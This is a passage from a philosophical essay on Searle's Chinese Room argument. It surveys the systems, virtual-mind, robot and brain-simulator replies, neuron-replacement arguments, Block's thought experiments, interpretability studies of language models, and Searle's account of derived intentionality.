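If the memorised program does produce understanding, the one who understands may not be the English speaker. Cole and the philosopher Ned Block compare the result to multiple personality. On their view, one person in the head speaks only English and the other only Chinese, so we shouldn't expect the English speaker to know what the Chinese speaker means. Dennett suggested either two people in one body or an English speaker engulfed within a larger person who understands Chinese. Damper complains that Dennett never makes clear which he believes.

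In *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind* (Hayes, Harnad and colleagues, 1992), the computer scientist Patrick Hayes doubts that a man who consciously follows the rules is running the program at all, because he can always decide to have a nap instead, a choice a computer doesn't have. Hayes allows that the man would be running the program if the rules might somehow become automatic in his brain. But then a question in Chinese would send him into a kind of coma, since something else would need his ears, his jaw and his attention to answer it.

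Hayes suggests asking the man in Chinese what is in his left trouser pocket. Perhaps his hand would reach into the pocket to find out, without his knowing why. Or someone could propose in English, while he is working on an answer, that they forget the rules and get a coffee. Searle's man might well agree. But if the reply were a question in Chinese about what those strange noises were, it would be natural to say that a second person had taken over.

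The man in Searle's version can stop the process for a coffee break, but an anaesthetist can stop anyone's mental processes, so the possibility of a break doesn't rule out a second mind. Block, who also took part in the discussion, saw no reason why a program couldn't run on a system that had a mind of its own. But Hayes's examples do show how much Searle leaves out. Searle says that the man has memorised the rules, but he doesn't say who would reach into the pocket.

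### The virtual mind reply

Other critics say that the running program might create a new mind that understands Chinese, distinct from both the man and the whole system of man, rules and paper. They call it a virtual mind, by analogy with a character in a video game. A console can run a character who is stupid and speaks only English without having those traits itself, and it could also be running another character who is clever and speaks Chinese.

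Marvin Minsky suggested a reply of this kind when Searle's paper appeared in 1980, as did Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher. The philosopher Tim Maudlin took it up in a 1989 paper mainly about whether a computer made from buckets of water could be conscious. He wrote that Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", and later that Searle had not adequately answered the point. In the 1992 discussion, the computer scientist Donald Perlis compared the two minds to levels in a computer, where simple operations at one level carry out more complex instructions at the next. On this view, Searle's brain produces his mind, and his mind carries out the simple operations for another mind at the level above.

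Cole defends the reply by considering a fuller conversation than Schank's program could hold. That program could answer only a few questions about what other people did in restaurants, but Searle means his conclusion to cover a program that could pass any Turing test. An interrogator could ask such a program how tall it is, where it lives, what it had for breakfast and what it thinks of Mao. Searle's own height, breakfast and opinions would not affect the answers, and he would contribute little except his industriousness. Cole concludes that if running the program creates any understanding of Chinese, the one who understands is someone other than Searle.

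Cole also imagines one program that answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. In Chinese, it describes one life and set of opinions and denies knowing any Korean. In Korean, it describes a different life and denies knowing any Chinese. A single mind can't both know Korean and not know it, so if these are minds, there are two. Since there is only one man and one system, Cole argues that neither mind can be identical with the man or with the system.

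The "if" matters because a novelist can write letters from two characters who speak different languages and disagree about Mao, and we don't think this creates two extra minds. But the novelist understands the letters, whereas the man in the room understands neither set of answers, and the programmers may never have thought of the questions. Cole's example doesn't show that the characters are real minds, but it does make it hard to say that the answers are simply the man's own.

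### Harnad and Penrose against virtual minds

In *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, Harnad recalls hearing in 1979 that the journal he edited had secured Searle's paper. He later became one of the main opponents of the systems reply. In the exchange with Hayes and colleagues, he says that a "virtual mind" is only a system of symbols that people can consistently interpret as if it had a mind. He argues that people who also believe the mind is there forget that they supplied the interpretation. He adds that anyone who rejects the distinction between having a property and being interpretable as having it should also reject the distinction between real and simulated fires.

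Harnad also thinks that Searle found a way around the problem of other minds. Ordinarily we can't observe directly whether a machine understands, but a person can run the program himself and honestly report that he doesn't understand. Insisting that there is some further understanding despite his report seems to Harnad to go against the most direct evidence there is.

How directly the man's report bears on whether the system understands depends on where the report comes from. In *Searle's Inside Man*, the blogger zinbiel imagines giving the room separate slots for Chinese and English. Someone posts a story about burgers through the Chinese slot and then asks through the English slot, "Do you know what we've been discussing?" The man says he doesn't, though he suspects it was something in Chinese. He answers using his own brain, without consulting the rule book. When someone asks the same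 question in Chinese, the reply is "Of course I know." The man has handled every step of the program, but zinbiel compares this to reviewing a film after watching it one pixel at a time.

The example of the two slots shows that the man's "no" is weak evidence about the Chinese speaker, if there is one. The Chinese "yes" is also weak evidence, because a program good enough to pass the Turing test would print it whether or not anyone understood the question. Each side can therefore reject the answer that the other relies on.

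The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose objects to the virtual mind by extending a scenario of Searle's, in which a gymnasium full of English speakers do the work of the units in a neural network. In Penrose's version, the people of India do the processing. He finds it very implausible that a disembodied understanding would accompany their activity without affecting anyone's consciousness. Copeland thinks the fallacy of arguing from the parts to the whole is even more obvious in the gymnasium case. Penrose makes the idea of a separate mind feel strange, but he doesn't explain why the workers should be aware of it if it existed. The understanding would also hardly be disembodied, since it would depend on the physical activity of all those people.

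According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Christian Kaernbach reported in 2005 that he had tested the virtual mind theory empirically, with negative results. The theory would be hard to refute with any experiment that relied on what the person running the program noticed, since it predicts that that person would notice nothing.

### How long the man would take

Searle and his critics quarrelled in The New York Review of Books over their misquoting his "bits of paper" as "a few slips of paper". Both phrases make the paperwork sound manageable, and the critics asked how he could think the difference was so dramatic.

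A language model with 7 billion parameters is small by current standards. The parameters are numbers fixed by training, and most of them are weights, the strengths of the connections in a neural network. Each unit in the network multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection and adds up the results. Each weight therefore requires about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, every time the model processes a token, which is a word or part of a word. That is about 14 billion operations per token, not counting the extra work of relating the token to earlier ones. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so if the man did one operation every second and never slept, he would need about 440 years for each token.

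Searle's story of the burned hamburger and the question about it come to roughly fifty tokens in English. The model has to process all of them, so the man would work for about 22,000 years before he could begin the answer. To go outdoors, he would first have to memorise the parameters, and just reading them at one a second would take more than 220 years.

Some critics think that such numbers undermine Searle's intuition. Damper reports that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter accused Searle of inviting readers to identify with a non-human and passing it off as a human, since no human could work nearly fast enough. Dennett holds that speed is essential to intelligence, because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to respond isn't intelligent in practice. The psychologist Steven Pinker applies the Churchlands' example of the magnet in the dark room. He thinks a slow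 enough computation doesn't look like understanding to us, just as slow enough waves don't look like light.

Maudlin disagrees with Dennett and thinks that extreme slowness is compatible with thought and consciousness. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. John Preston, who co-edited a book of essays on the room, says it doesn't matter in principle whether a human could work fast enough or memorise the program. This fits Searle's setup, since the program is the same at one operation a second as at a trillion. A defender who says the man is too slow has added a condition about the hardware.

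But scale can affect how much we can infer from the man's ignorance, even if it makes no difference to whether the system understands. After 440 years of arithmetic he would certainly not know what the story was about, but we wouldn't expect him to, whether or not the system understood it, because he would have seen only one sum after another. His position would be very like that of Cole's neurons. Schank can't use this argument, however, because SAM was a far smaller program with only a few scripts, and a patient man might get through it by hand.

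### Proof and plausibility

Perlis says that Searle claims to have disproved computationalism but hasn't, because he gives no argument against a mind at a higher level. Harnad replies in the same exchange that Searle never needed a proof, since we are right to think a stone doesn't understand Chinese even though nobody can prove it. He thinks the room shows that computationalism has implausible consequences, which is a good reason to reject it. Perlis answers that computationalism simply is the view that the right symbol-handling produces a mind, which Harnad treats as an implausible consequence of it, and that anyone who finds this implausible after hearing about the room already disbelieved it.

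Perlis goes too far there, since someone could be undecided about computationalism until the story showed them what it implied. But the vivid part of the story is the man's ignorance. If the implausibility comes mainly from that, it depends on the same doubtful inference from the man to the system, and framing the argument in terms of plausibility doesn't make that inference more reliable.

Blocking that step doesn't show that any system understands. The philosopher Michael Shaffer agrees with Searle that the familiar versions of the systems reply beg the question, and he defends only a weaker version, on which understanding could possibly emerge from complex symbol-handling. Copeland claims even less, objecting only to Searle's reasoning. He agrees that SAM doesn't understand stories, but he doesn't think the man's ignorance shows this. Someone who believes that a better program would understand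 needs to say what it has that SAM lacks, and pointing out that the man is only part of the system doesn't do that.

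## Functionalist replies

Functionalists think that SAM lacks internal states with the right causal roles, but that a better program might have them. On their view, a state of the machine could be about hamburgers because of its causes and effects.

Searle's third axiom says that syntax alone neither constitutes meaning nor suffices for it. Many functionalists accept this for symbols on paper but deny that a running computer, whose physical states cause one another, is syntax alone. Nothing inside the computer recognises symbols by their shape, as the man in the room does. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone could describe a toaster as a device for rewriting light squares as dark ones, but nobody sees a philosophical problem in how it gets from that syntax to actual toast.

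Rey adds that a program's symbols can have meanings even if its rules don't refer to those meanings. A librarian can shelve books about beetles purely by the numbers on their spines, and the books are still about beetles. Searle, who later argued that even computation exists only relative to an observer, could reply that the books are about beetles only because people write and read them. Functionalists therefore need a source of meaning other than writers and readers, and they have proposed several kinds of causal role that might supply it.

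### Meaning from other symbols

According to conceptual role semantics, a symbol gets its meaning from its connections with other symbols in the same system. The theory works best for logical words. Suppose a program uses the mark #. Whenever it has stored "P # Q", it may also store "P" and "Q". Whenever it has stored both "P" and "Q", it may store "P # Q". The mark could hardly mean anything except "and", and it would still mean that if the programmer had labelled it "or".

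Names of things are harder to explain. In the encyclopedia's example, a computer state might represent kiwis because it is linked to states for "bird" and "flightless", and the state for "flightless" might get its content from a negation attached to a state for being able to fly. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport has long defended such a theory, which he calls syntactic semantics. Searle considers his third axiom a logical truth, but Rapaport calls it empirically false in *To Think or Not to Think* (1988).

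Rapaport (2007), in *How Helen Keller used syntactic semantics to escape from a Chinese Room*, starts from standard definitions of syntax and semantics. Syntax concerns relations among the members of one set, such as the marks of a language, while semantics concerns relations between two sets, such as the marks and the things they stand for. Rapaport argues that a thinker can merge the two sets by forming internal representatives of the things and of the relations between words and things. Relations between words and the world then become relations among the thinker's own symbols. He borrows an example from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who suggested that people represent numbers as spoken words, as Arabic numerals and as positions on a mental number line. The number line gives the words and numerals their meaning, but all three are in the same brain.

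Rapaport works with SNePS, a computer system that stores information as a network. To record that humans are mammals, it uses one node linked to the word "humans", another linked to "mammals", and a third that makes the first a subclass of the second. Without the two words, the same network could equally record that violins are instruments. A bigger network rules out more alternatives, for example by including the fact that humans have mothers, which violins don't. But however big it gets, something else might be arranged in the same way. Rapaport more or less accepts this. He says that a computer with our theory of arithmetic need not interpret the numerals as we do, but that your concept of six needn't match mine either, and "all that counts is that we can count with them."

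That answer works well for numbers but less well for hamburgers, because we expect someone who knows what a hamburger is to be able to pick one out. Harnad objects that symbols defined only by other symbols are circular, like dictionary definitions. Rapaport replies that the brain is a closed system too. Everything it receives from the world becomes neuron firings. Those firings and their connections are enough for us to understand language, even though a description of them would be purely syntactic. He is right that the brain has only its own activity to work with. But light and sound cause some of that activity, and his theory seems to depend on such causes. In 1988 he wrote that a string of words has a meaning in a network "linked to direct causal representations of the world". SAM had a network of sorts, but it was not linked to the world in this way.

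Rapaport's human example is Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind in early childhood. She thought the key to her success was learning that everything has a name. Her teacher had let water run over one of her hands while spelling the word into the other. Rapaport holds that the water and the spelling both reached her as sensations, and that she came to understand by connecting them in her mind. The philosopher Jason Ford objected that Keller was never in a Chinese Room. According to Rapaport's *Yes, She Was!* (2010), Ford thinks Rapaport and Searle are at cross purposes because they use "syntax" and "semantics" differently. Rapaport says Ford misunderstood him, but the objection has some force. The man in the room gets only marks on paper, whereas Keller felt the water. If that feeling counts as another symbol, "syntax" covers much that Searle never meant by it.

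Jahren (1990), in *Can semantics be syntactic?*, defends Searle by arguing that Rapaport's arguments seem convincing only to someone who has already assumed the foundations of strong AI. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, says that language models operate syntactically in his broad sense, but that it is "not at all clear" that they understand language. One can believe that relations among symbols could be enough for meaning and still doubt that a particular system has the right relations.

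### The robot reply

People at Yale suggested to Searle that the computer should go inside a robot with a television camera to see with, and arms and legs for walking, hammering nails, eating and drinking. Hamburgers would then help cause the robot's hamburger symbol, which would help cause the robot to reach for one.

Searle first points out that the robot reply is incompatible with strong AI, because it makes understanding depend on causal relations with the world as well as on the program. Many of its defenders are willing to give up strong AI, since they can still deny that a machine's symbols get their meaning only from the people who design or use it.

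Searle then puts himself inside the robot. He receives Chinese symbols and hands others back according to his English rules. He doesn't know that some of the incoming symbols come from the camera, or that some of those he hands back drive the motors. He doesn't see what the camera sees, and he doesn't intend to move an arm. Searle concludes that the robot has no intentional states and moves only as a result of its wiring and program.

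This again infers that the system doesn't understand because the man doesn't, an inference that failed in the original room. Fodor, who supported the robot reply in 1980, argued that a little man in the head may be the wrong kind of causal link between symbols and the world, but that this doesn't show that every link would be wrong. In the encyclopedia's example, someone asks the robot in Chinese what it sees. It might answer "I see you!", while Searle, reached by telephone, would complain about his four walls and endless instruction books. If the robot then destroyed much of Tokyo, Searle would not be guilty of homicide, because he wasn't the agent. This is persuasive, but it leaves open whether the agent was the robot or whoever built it.

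Harnad's 1990 paper *The Symbol Grounding Problem* explains in more detail how symbols might connect with things. He imagines trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. He proposes that a system must be able to sort things by what its senses pick up to escape this circle. It learns which features distinguish horses and which distinguish stripes, and names each category. It can then learn new words from descriptions that use those names. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, and hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, could recognise a zebra at first sight.

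Harnad also thinks that Searle's man can't do all of this by hand. The man can shuffle the numbers that a camera sends him, but he isn't doing the camera's job of responding to light. The Chinese Room argument works only if the man does everything that is supposed to produce understanding, so it doesn't refute a theory in which sensors help produce it. In later work, though, Harnad says that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack feeling, including the feeling of understanding.

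A more serious problem for the robot reply is explaining how a robot could be mistaken. Suppose a robot's kiwi symbol also becomes active when it sees a brown hen in poor light. If a symbol means whatever causes it, this one means "kiwi or badly lit hen", and the robot hasn't made a mistake. But a belief has to be capable of being false, so a causal theory needs to say which causes fix the meaning and which produce errors. Fodor, Fred Dretske and others have proposed ways of doing this, some of which appeal to how a state acquired its function, but philosophers have not agreed on any of them.

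### A brain made of water pipes

Another group of Searle's critics proposed a program that would simulate the actual sequence of neuron firings at the synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) of a Chinese speaker who is hearing stories and answering questions. If we deny that the machine understands, they asked, wouldn't we also have to deny that the Chinese speaker does?

Searle finds the brain simulator reply an odd one for a supporter of AI to make, because he had thought the whole point of strong AI was that we could learn how the mind works without studying the brain. The philosopher Andy Clark reasonably answers that functionalists still have to decide how detailed the relevant functional roles are. He agrees with Searle that Schank's program SAM knows nothing about restaurants, but he thinks the roles that matter are finer than SAM's rules, at about the level of a neural network.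 He calls this view microfunctionalism. Someone who copies a brain at that level is still copying its organisation, not its material.

Searle replies by imagining that the man operates an elaborate set of water pipes. When Chinese symbols arrive, he looks up in his English program which valves to open and close. Each connection between pipes corresponds to a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, and after he turns the right taps, the answers come out at the far end. Searle thinks it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. If someone says that the two together do, Searle answers that the man could get rid of the pipes and do all the "neuron firings" in his imagination. He concludes that the simulation copies the wrong feature of the brain, because it reproduces the formal pattern of the firings but not the power to produce intentional states.

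The encyclopedia notes that Searle's water-pipe version of the room relies on different evidence from the original. In the original, we relied on what the man could tell us about himself, but now he only operates the plumbing, and we rely on a feeling that plumbing doesn't understand things. Kurzweil thinks brains would fare no better by this test, because they work by changing the concentrations of chemicals that are meaningless in themselves. Searle also says the pipes show that formal properties can exist without the relevant causal ones, but this assumes that the pipes don't understand, which is what he set out to prove. However, his critics haven't shown that understanding is possible without brain chemistry either.

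### Replacing neurons one at a time

The usual argument that the material is dispensable starts with a human brain and changes it gradually. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn suggested it in 1980, in a mocking description of what Searle's view implied. As chips took over from your brain cells, you would go on talking just as before, but at some point your words would become mere noises to you. Chalmers developed the argument in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), where it concerns conscious experience. In outline it runs:

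1. A surgeon replaces one of a person's neurons with a chip that responds to incoming signals exactly as the neuron did and sends out the same signals.
2. The rest of the brain receives what it would have received anyway, so the person's behaviour stays the same.
3. The surgeon repeats the operation until no neurons remain. At every stage the person says and does what he would otherwise have said and done.
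4. Suppose the brain made of chips has no experience. Then the person's experience either stopped at a single replacement or faded over many.
5. If it stopped at a single replacement, one chip among billions made the difference between a full conscious life and none at all.
6. If it faded, then at some stage the person barely saw any colour but insisted that everything looked as bright as ever. He would be rational and attentive and yet badly wrong about his own experience.
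7. Both possibilities are very implausible, so the experience probably survives.

Chalmers imagines a switch that moves a person back and forth between a neural circuit and its silicon copy. If the two produced different experiences, colours might change before the person's eyes with every flip of the switch, but the person would notice nothing. Chalmers finds this implausible and concludes that any system with the same fine-grained organisation as a conscious brain has the same kind of experience. He considers this a law of nature but grants that a copy without experience is conceivable. So he is not a functionalist about what consciousness is, though he agrees with functionalists about which systems have it.

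Searle described a similar case four years earlier, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Doctors treat a patient's failing brain with silicon chips, beginning with the parts responsible for sight. Searle considers three possible outcomes. The patient's mental life might continue unchanged. His experience might shrink while his behaviour stays normal. In that case he would be horrified to hear his own voice say, outside his control, that he sees a red object when he sees nothing. Or he might remain fully conscious but gradually lose control of his body until the doctors believe his mind has gone. Searle takes these cases to show that experience and behaviour can each occur without the other.

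Searle imagines a patient whose neurons are gradually replaced with silicon chips. Chalmers says we should expect the patient's mind and behaviour to stay the same. Searle accepts that this could happen, but only if the chips have the brain's power to produce a mind, and not just because they pass on the same signals. Searle also describes a case where the patient stays conscious but becomes paralysed. This doesn't count against Chalmers's view, because chips that did the neurons' job would keep the patient's muscles working.

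The remaining case is the patient whose horror is hard to explain. "I'm going blind" is a new thought, but every chip is sending the signals that a neuron would have sent, and every remaining neuron is firing as it would have fired, so nothing has changed in this activity that could be the new thought. Searle would do better to drop the horror and say that experience fades without the patient realising. But this is the possibility in step 6. It isn't contradictory, and some people who are blind from brain damage deny that they are blind. However, their brains aren't working normally, whereas this patient's brain would be passing every signal correctly.

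Two thought experiments apply the neuron-replacement argument to the Chinese Room. In the encyclopedia's version, a disease destroys Otto's neurons one by one. Surgeons replace them with artificial ones that Searle controls by radio from the room, using valves and switches, and Otto carries on as before. Chalmers imagines a tiny demon doing the job of each neuron. One demon gradually takes over the others' work, tracking their states on slips of paper, until it does everything and is in the same position as the man with the rule book. If Otto's mind would survive each of these steps, the demon's ignorance of Otto's thoughts does not show that Otto has no mind.

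The replacement argument assumes that something other than a neuron could do exactly what a neuron does, including respond to hormones and change its connections over time. That may be false in practice. Dennett, who opposes Searle's argument, thinks it "empirically unlikely" that the right sorts of programs could run on anything but organic human brains. The replacement argument also covers only systems that closely copy a brain. No series of small replacements turns a brain into SAM or a language model, so the argument gives us no reason to think that they understand anything.

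### Block's nation and his lookup table

Block defended a version of the systems reply, but he also produced two of the best-known objections in this area. In 1978 he imagined the people of China playing the part of a brain. In a common version, each citizen has a list of telephone numbers and calls everyone on it when his own phone rings, without passing on any message. The lists are arranged so that the pattern of calls matches the pattern of firings in the brain of a person in pain. Block doubted that the nation would be in pain when nobody in it was. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so each of China's 1.4 billion people would have to stand in for about sixty of them, but this practical difficulty doesn't affect the argument.

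Block's imagined nation is most damaging to the view that copying a brain's organisation is enough to produce a mind, because the nation copies that organisation. It also challenges the robot reply, since in Block's own version the citizens control an artificial body by radio. It has less force against a theory that deals only with meaning, because Block was mainly interested in sensations, and it is easier to accept that a pattern of phone calls could represent hamburgers than that it could feel pain.

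Functionalists can respond with Chalmers's gradual replacement argument. If citizens with radios replaced a person's neurons one at a time, at what point would the pain stop? The argument implies that the nation could suffer, so anyone who finds this absurd has to say where it goes wrong. Our intuitions don't help much here, because we have no experience of nations organised like brains. Clark, following the philosopher William Lycan, concedes only that a system with large units, such as a whole office of clerks for each part of the mind, might have the right overall organisation and feel nothing. He takes this as a reason to look for finer-grained functional roles rather than as a refutation of functionalism.

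Block's other example, from a 1981 paper, is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the whole exchange so far and types the next line. It could pass the Turing test, but Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster, and that all the intelligence it displays belongs to its programmers.

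Nobody could build Block's machine. If the interrogator had only 1,000 sensible remarks to choose from at each turn, there would be 10<sup>90</sup> possible series of thirty remarks, and the observable universe contains only about 10<sup>80</atoms></sup> atoms. But the machine only has to be possible in principle, because Block is arguing against the claim that passing the test is all there is to intelligence, and his argument is very effective against that claim.

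A machine that converses by looking up replies in a table of stored conversations does little damage to functionalism, and in a way supports it, because the fault lies in how the machine works inside. The word "hamburger" in its memory is connected with "bun" or "eat" only by appearing in some of the same conversations, so it doesn't have the role that conceptual role semantics requires. Nor does the machine resemble a copied brain. The example is a problem for a simple form of the robot reply, though. A robot could look up its movements in a table of everything its camera might detect, and it would then respond correctly to hamburgers without anything like a concept of one. So the right connections with the world can't be enough without some internal organisation as well.

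### Structure inside language models

Behaviour alone won't settle whether a language model is closer to the lookup table or to a network of concepts. Some linguists thought they could answer the question by looking at how such models learn. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn meaning, which they define as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. They imagine a very clever octopus that taps an undersea cable and listens to two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchanging messages. It learns to predict the replies so well that it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It can manage small talk. But when the other castaway writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because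 it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

Contrary to this prediction, later chatbots readily give advice about bears. The argument still has defenders in principle, but it depends on what meaning is. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that much of a word's meaning lies in its conceptual role, which a model could learn from text. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen instead appealed to words' connections with the world. People who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because they learned the word from a community that uses it for those trees. A model's training text comes from the same community, so its words may also refer to things, because of how people use them.

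Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* makes a similar criticism of Searle himself. It says his claim that computers have only syntax was arguably true of the programs he knew, but is false of language models, which map words onto meanings. Relations inside a model would still be syntax in Rapaport's broad sense, however closely they matched what people mean. But Rapaport offers a useful caution about the popular description of language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that stitch words together by probability. At bottom, he says, human brains only fire neurons, yet almost everyone agrees that this produces meaning.

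The premise that models learn from form alone has also become less accurate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses "language model" for systems that process images and commands to tools as well as text. It uses "agent" for such a model together with a harness, a program that passes the model's output to tools and returns the results. This resembles the robot reply in practice, although Searle would regard the images and results as more symbols for the man in the room.

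Researchers have also looked inside the models, and the best-known early case involved the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model on lists of moves, using one symbol for each of the sixty squares where a player can put a disc. They gave it no rules and no picture of a board, but it learned to make legal moves almost every time. They then trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out from the model's internal activity which squares were empty, black or white. At its best, the probe was wrong about fewer than 2 per cent of squares, compared with about a quarter for probes of an untrained model.

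A probe might find a pattern that the model never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the model's internal activity to what it would have been if a disc had been the other colour. The model's next moves then mostly fitted the altered board. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that a much simpler probe worked if it classified discs as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white. This counts against the claim that the board exists only in the researchers' interpretation of the numbers, because researchers had started with a less suitable description and had to correct it.

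Othello is a tiny world, and the moves largely determine the board. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, studied Claude, an Anthropic model that people use for ordinary conversation. They took their idea from global workspace theory, which is about the brain. Most of what the brain does, such as keeping us upright, goes on without our knowledge. But according to the theory, a small part of its activity is available to many processes, and we can report it and reason with it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives planning a shopping trip as an example.

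The researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table showing how much each output of a system would change if each input changed slightly. Here the inputs are activations, the numbers the model computes as it turns input text into output text. The lens measures an activation's effect on the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. The researchers use it to identify which concepts the model is, in their phrase, "poised to verbalize", and they call the resulting set of representations the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, locate the J-space in a band of the model's intermediate layers, and MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) reports that it satisfied all five properties at issue.

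Anthropic was studying its own model, so results from outside laboratories would be welcome. It did invite comments from other experts, including Dehaene and the neurologist Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory. Dehaene and Naccache say the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions, while they discussed it with one of the researchers in May and June 2026.

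Functionalists consider this the right sort of evidence because it concerns what internal states do. A concept that a model can both report and reason with has a much richer role than an entry in Block's table, and conceptual role semantics can use that role to explain what the concept means. The evidence also counts against the idea that a language model only strings words together. It doesn't show that the model has feelings, because a state can be available for report and reasoning without there being anything it is like to have it.

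Searle could accept all these findings and keep his third axiom. Given enough time, the man in the room could do the calculations for a language model's activations and for the Jacobian lens by hand. He would then know that a certain pattern of numbers made a certain Chinese character more likely to appear later, but he still wouldn't know that the character was part of the word for "hamburger". A functionalist would reply that the pattern's role in the whole calculation gives it meaning, whether or not the man knows about it. More detailed measurements of that role can't settle this disagreement, because Searle claims that no such role would be enough for meaning.

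## How machine meaning is said to come from designers and users

Searle claims that no causal role inside a machine is enough for meaning. In 1980 he explained why a computer's answers are still useful by saying that any intentionality it seems to have is "solely in the minds" of its programmers and users, including the people who type in the questions and those who interpret the answers. Someone who types "2 plus 2 equals?" and reads "4" can learn something about numbers because, on this view, the "4" means four to the programmers and users, though not to the computer.

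Searle doesn't argue separately that a machine's meaning comes from its designers and users, because he takes the Chinese Room to show it. But the story is about a man who doesn't understand some symbols, and that alone doesn't show where the symbols get their meaning. Searle explains more in his later books about how something can get its meaning from somewhere else.

### Thirst, a lawn and a French sentence

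In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Searle compares three statements. The first is that he is thirsty because he has had nothing to drink all day. The second is that his lawn is thirsty because nobody has watered it for a week. The third is that "j'ai grand soif" means "I am very thirsty" in French.

Searle's statement that he is thirsty is true only if he feels thirsty, which includes a desire to drink. This is intrinsic, or original, intentionality, which nobody else has to confer. A lawn that people call thirsty has only as-if intentionality, which Searle says isn't a kind of intentionality at all. People call it thirsty because it is in a state in which a person would be thirsty.

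A French sentence meaning that the speaker is very thirsty has derived intentionality. It literally has that meaning, but the same string of letters could have meant something else, or nothing, if French speakers had used it differently. Maps of California and pictures of Winston Churchill also have derived intentionality.

On Searle's account, the "4" on a computer screen can really mean four, just as it would on paper. He denies only that the computer means anything by it. Saying that the computer thinks the answer is 4 is an as-if description, like saying that a carburettor knows when to enrich the fuel mixture.

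Searle puts thermostats in the as-if group too. McCarthy's 1979 remark about thermostats referred to the beliefs that the room is too hot, that it is too cold, and that it is all right. Searle argues that a real belief would need a content that could be true or false, and that it could be strong or weak, nervous or secure, even superstitious. McCarthy required much less, since he thought it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine if this gave the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He said that such descriptions are most useful for things whose structure we don't know well.

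A thermostat doesn't fit into just one group. The "20" on its dial has derived intentionality, and its "belief" that the room is cold is as-if intentionality. Many thermostats also contain a metal strip that bends as the room warms. Engineers chose the strip for this purpose, but it would bend even if no one had a use for it. If a causal theory of meaning like Dretske's is right, some machine states could be about the world because of reliable connections like this one, without anyone interpreting them.

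Searle argues that unless we distinguish original from as-if intentionality, everything has a mind. A falling stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth and were following the rule S = ½gt². He also quotes a pharmacology journal article that credits the gut with a "highly developed decision making ability". Daniel Dennett rejects Searle's distinction and applies the same reasoning to people. Searle has a good case against taking every useful description literally. But we can't tell from his examples how to classify a machine far more complicated than a thermostat, and he admits he isn't sure what to say about fleas and grasshoppers.

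### How people give marks their meaning

In *Meaning* (1983), a chapter of his book *Intentionality*, Searle treats language as a late product of evolution. Many species perceive things and act intentionally, and some have beliefs, but perhaps only humans have language. He therefore wants to explain what speakers mean in terms of mental states that don't depend on language.

His explanation relies on what he calls conditions of satisfaction. The belief that it is raining is satisfied, or true, if it is raining, and an intention to raise an arm is satisfied if the arm goes up because of the intention. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality*, Searle holds that what people say gets its conditions of satisfaction from those of the corresponding mental states. One of his examples is a soldier who has agreed to raise his arm if the enemy retreats:

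1. The soldier believes that the enemy is retreating. The belief is true only if the enemy is retreating.
2. He intends to raise his arm. The intention is satisfied if the arm goes up because of it.
3. He also intends the raised arm to be correct only if the enemy is retreating.

The third step gives the gesture its meaning. If he were only stretching, he would have the second intention without the third, and the gesture would mean nothing. If he were lying, he would lack the belief but would still mean that the enemy was retreating. Speech works similarly, except that the speaker can rely on existing conventions.

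This account works well for a phone that displays "Low battery", because a programmer decided in advance that the words should appear when the charge was low. It works less well for a new sentence from a language model, because nobody decided that the sentence should appear or what it should mean. The user who reads it can't supply the missing intention either, since understanding a signal isn't the same as giving it. If every meaningful sentence needed its own intention, the model's sentence wouldn't have even a derived meaning. To say that its meaning is derived, Searle has to rely on the conventions of the language.

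### The missing premise

To get from the Chinese Room to the claim that all machine meaning is derived, Searle needs something like this:

1. Running a program is not sufficient to give a machine's symbols meaning.
2. The symbols do have meaning, at least for the people who read them.
3. Any meaning they have comes either from the machine itself or from the people who program and use it.
4. Nothing else about the machine, alone or together with its program, gives its symbols meaning.
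5. Therefore all the meaning they have comes from the people who program and use it.

The Chinese Room argues for the first premise, but that premise alone doesn't establish the conclusion. Owning a piano isn't sufficient for making music, but it doesn't follow that every owner leaves the playing to others. Searle also needs the premise that the symbols have no other source of meaning, which premises 3 and 4 are meant to supply.

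Premise 4 is very plausible for Schank's SAM, which had no sensors and used only scripts that people wrote by hand. It is less plausible for a robot with a camera, and Searle's argument that the camera adds nothing depends on the ignorance of the man inside. Searle also allows that the right hardware might one day produce original intentionality. He may be right about every computer built so far, but showing this requires considering what each machine has besides its program. Premise 3 is doubtful too, because it leaves out everyone except programmers and users.

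### The wall that runs WordStar

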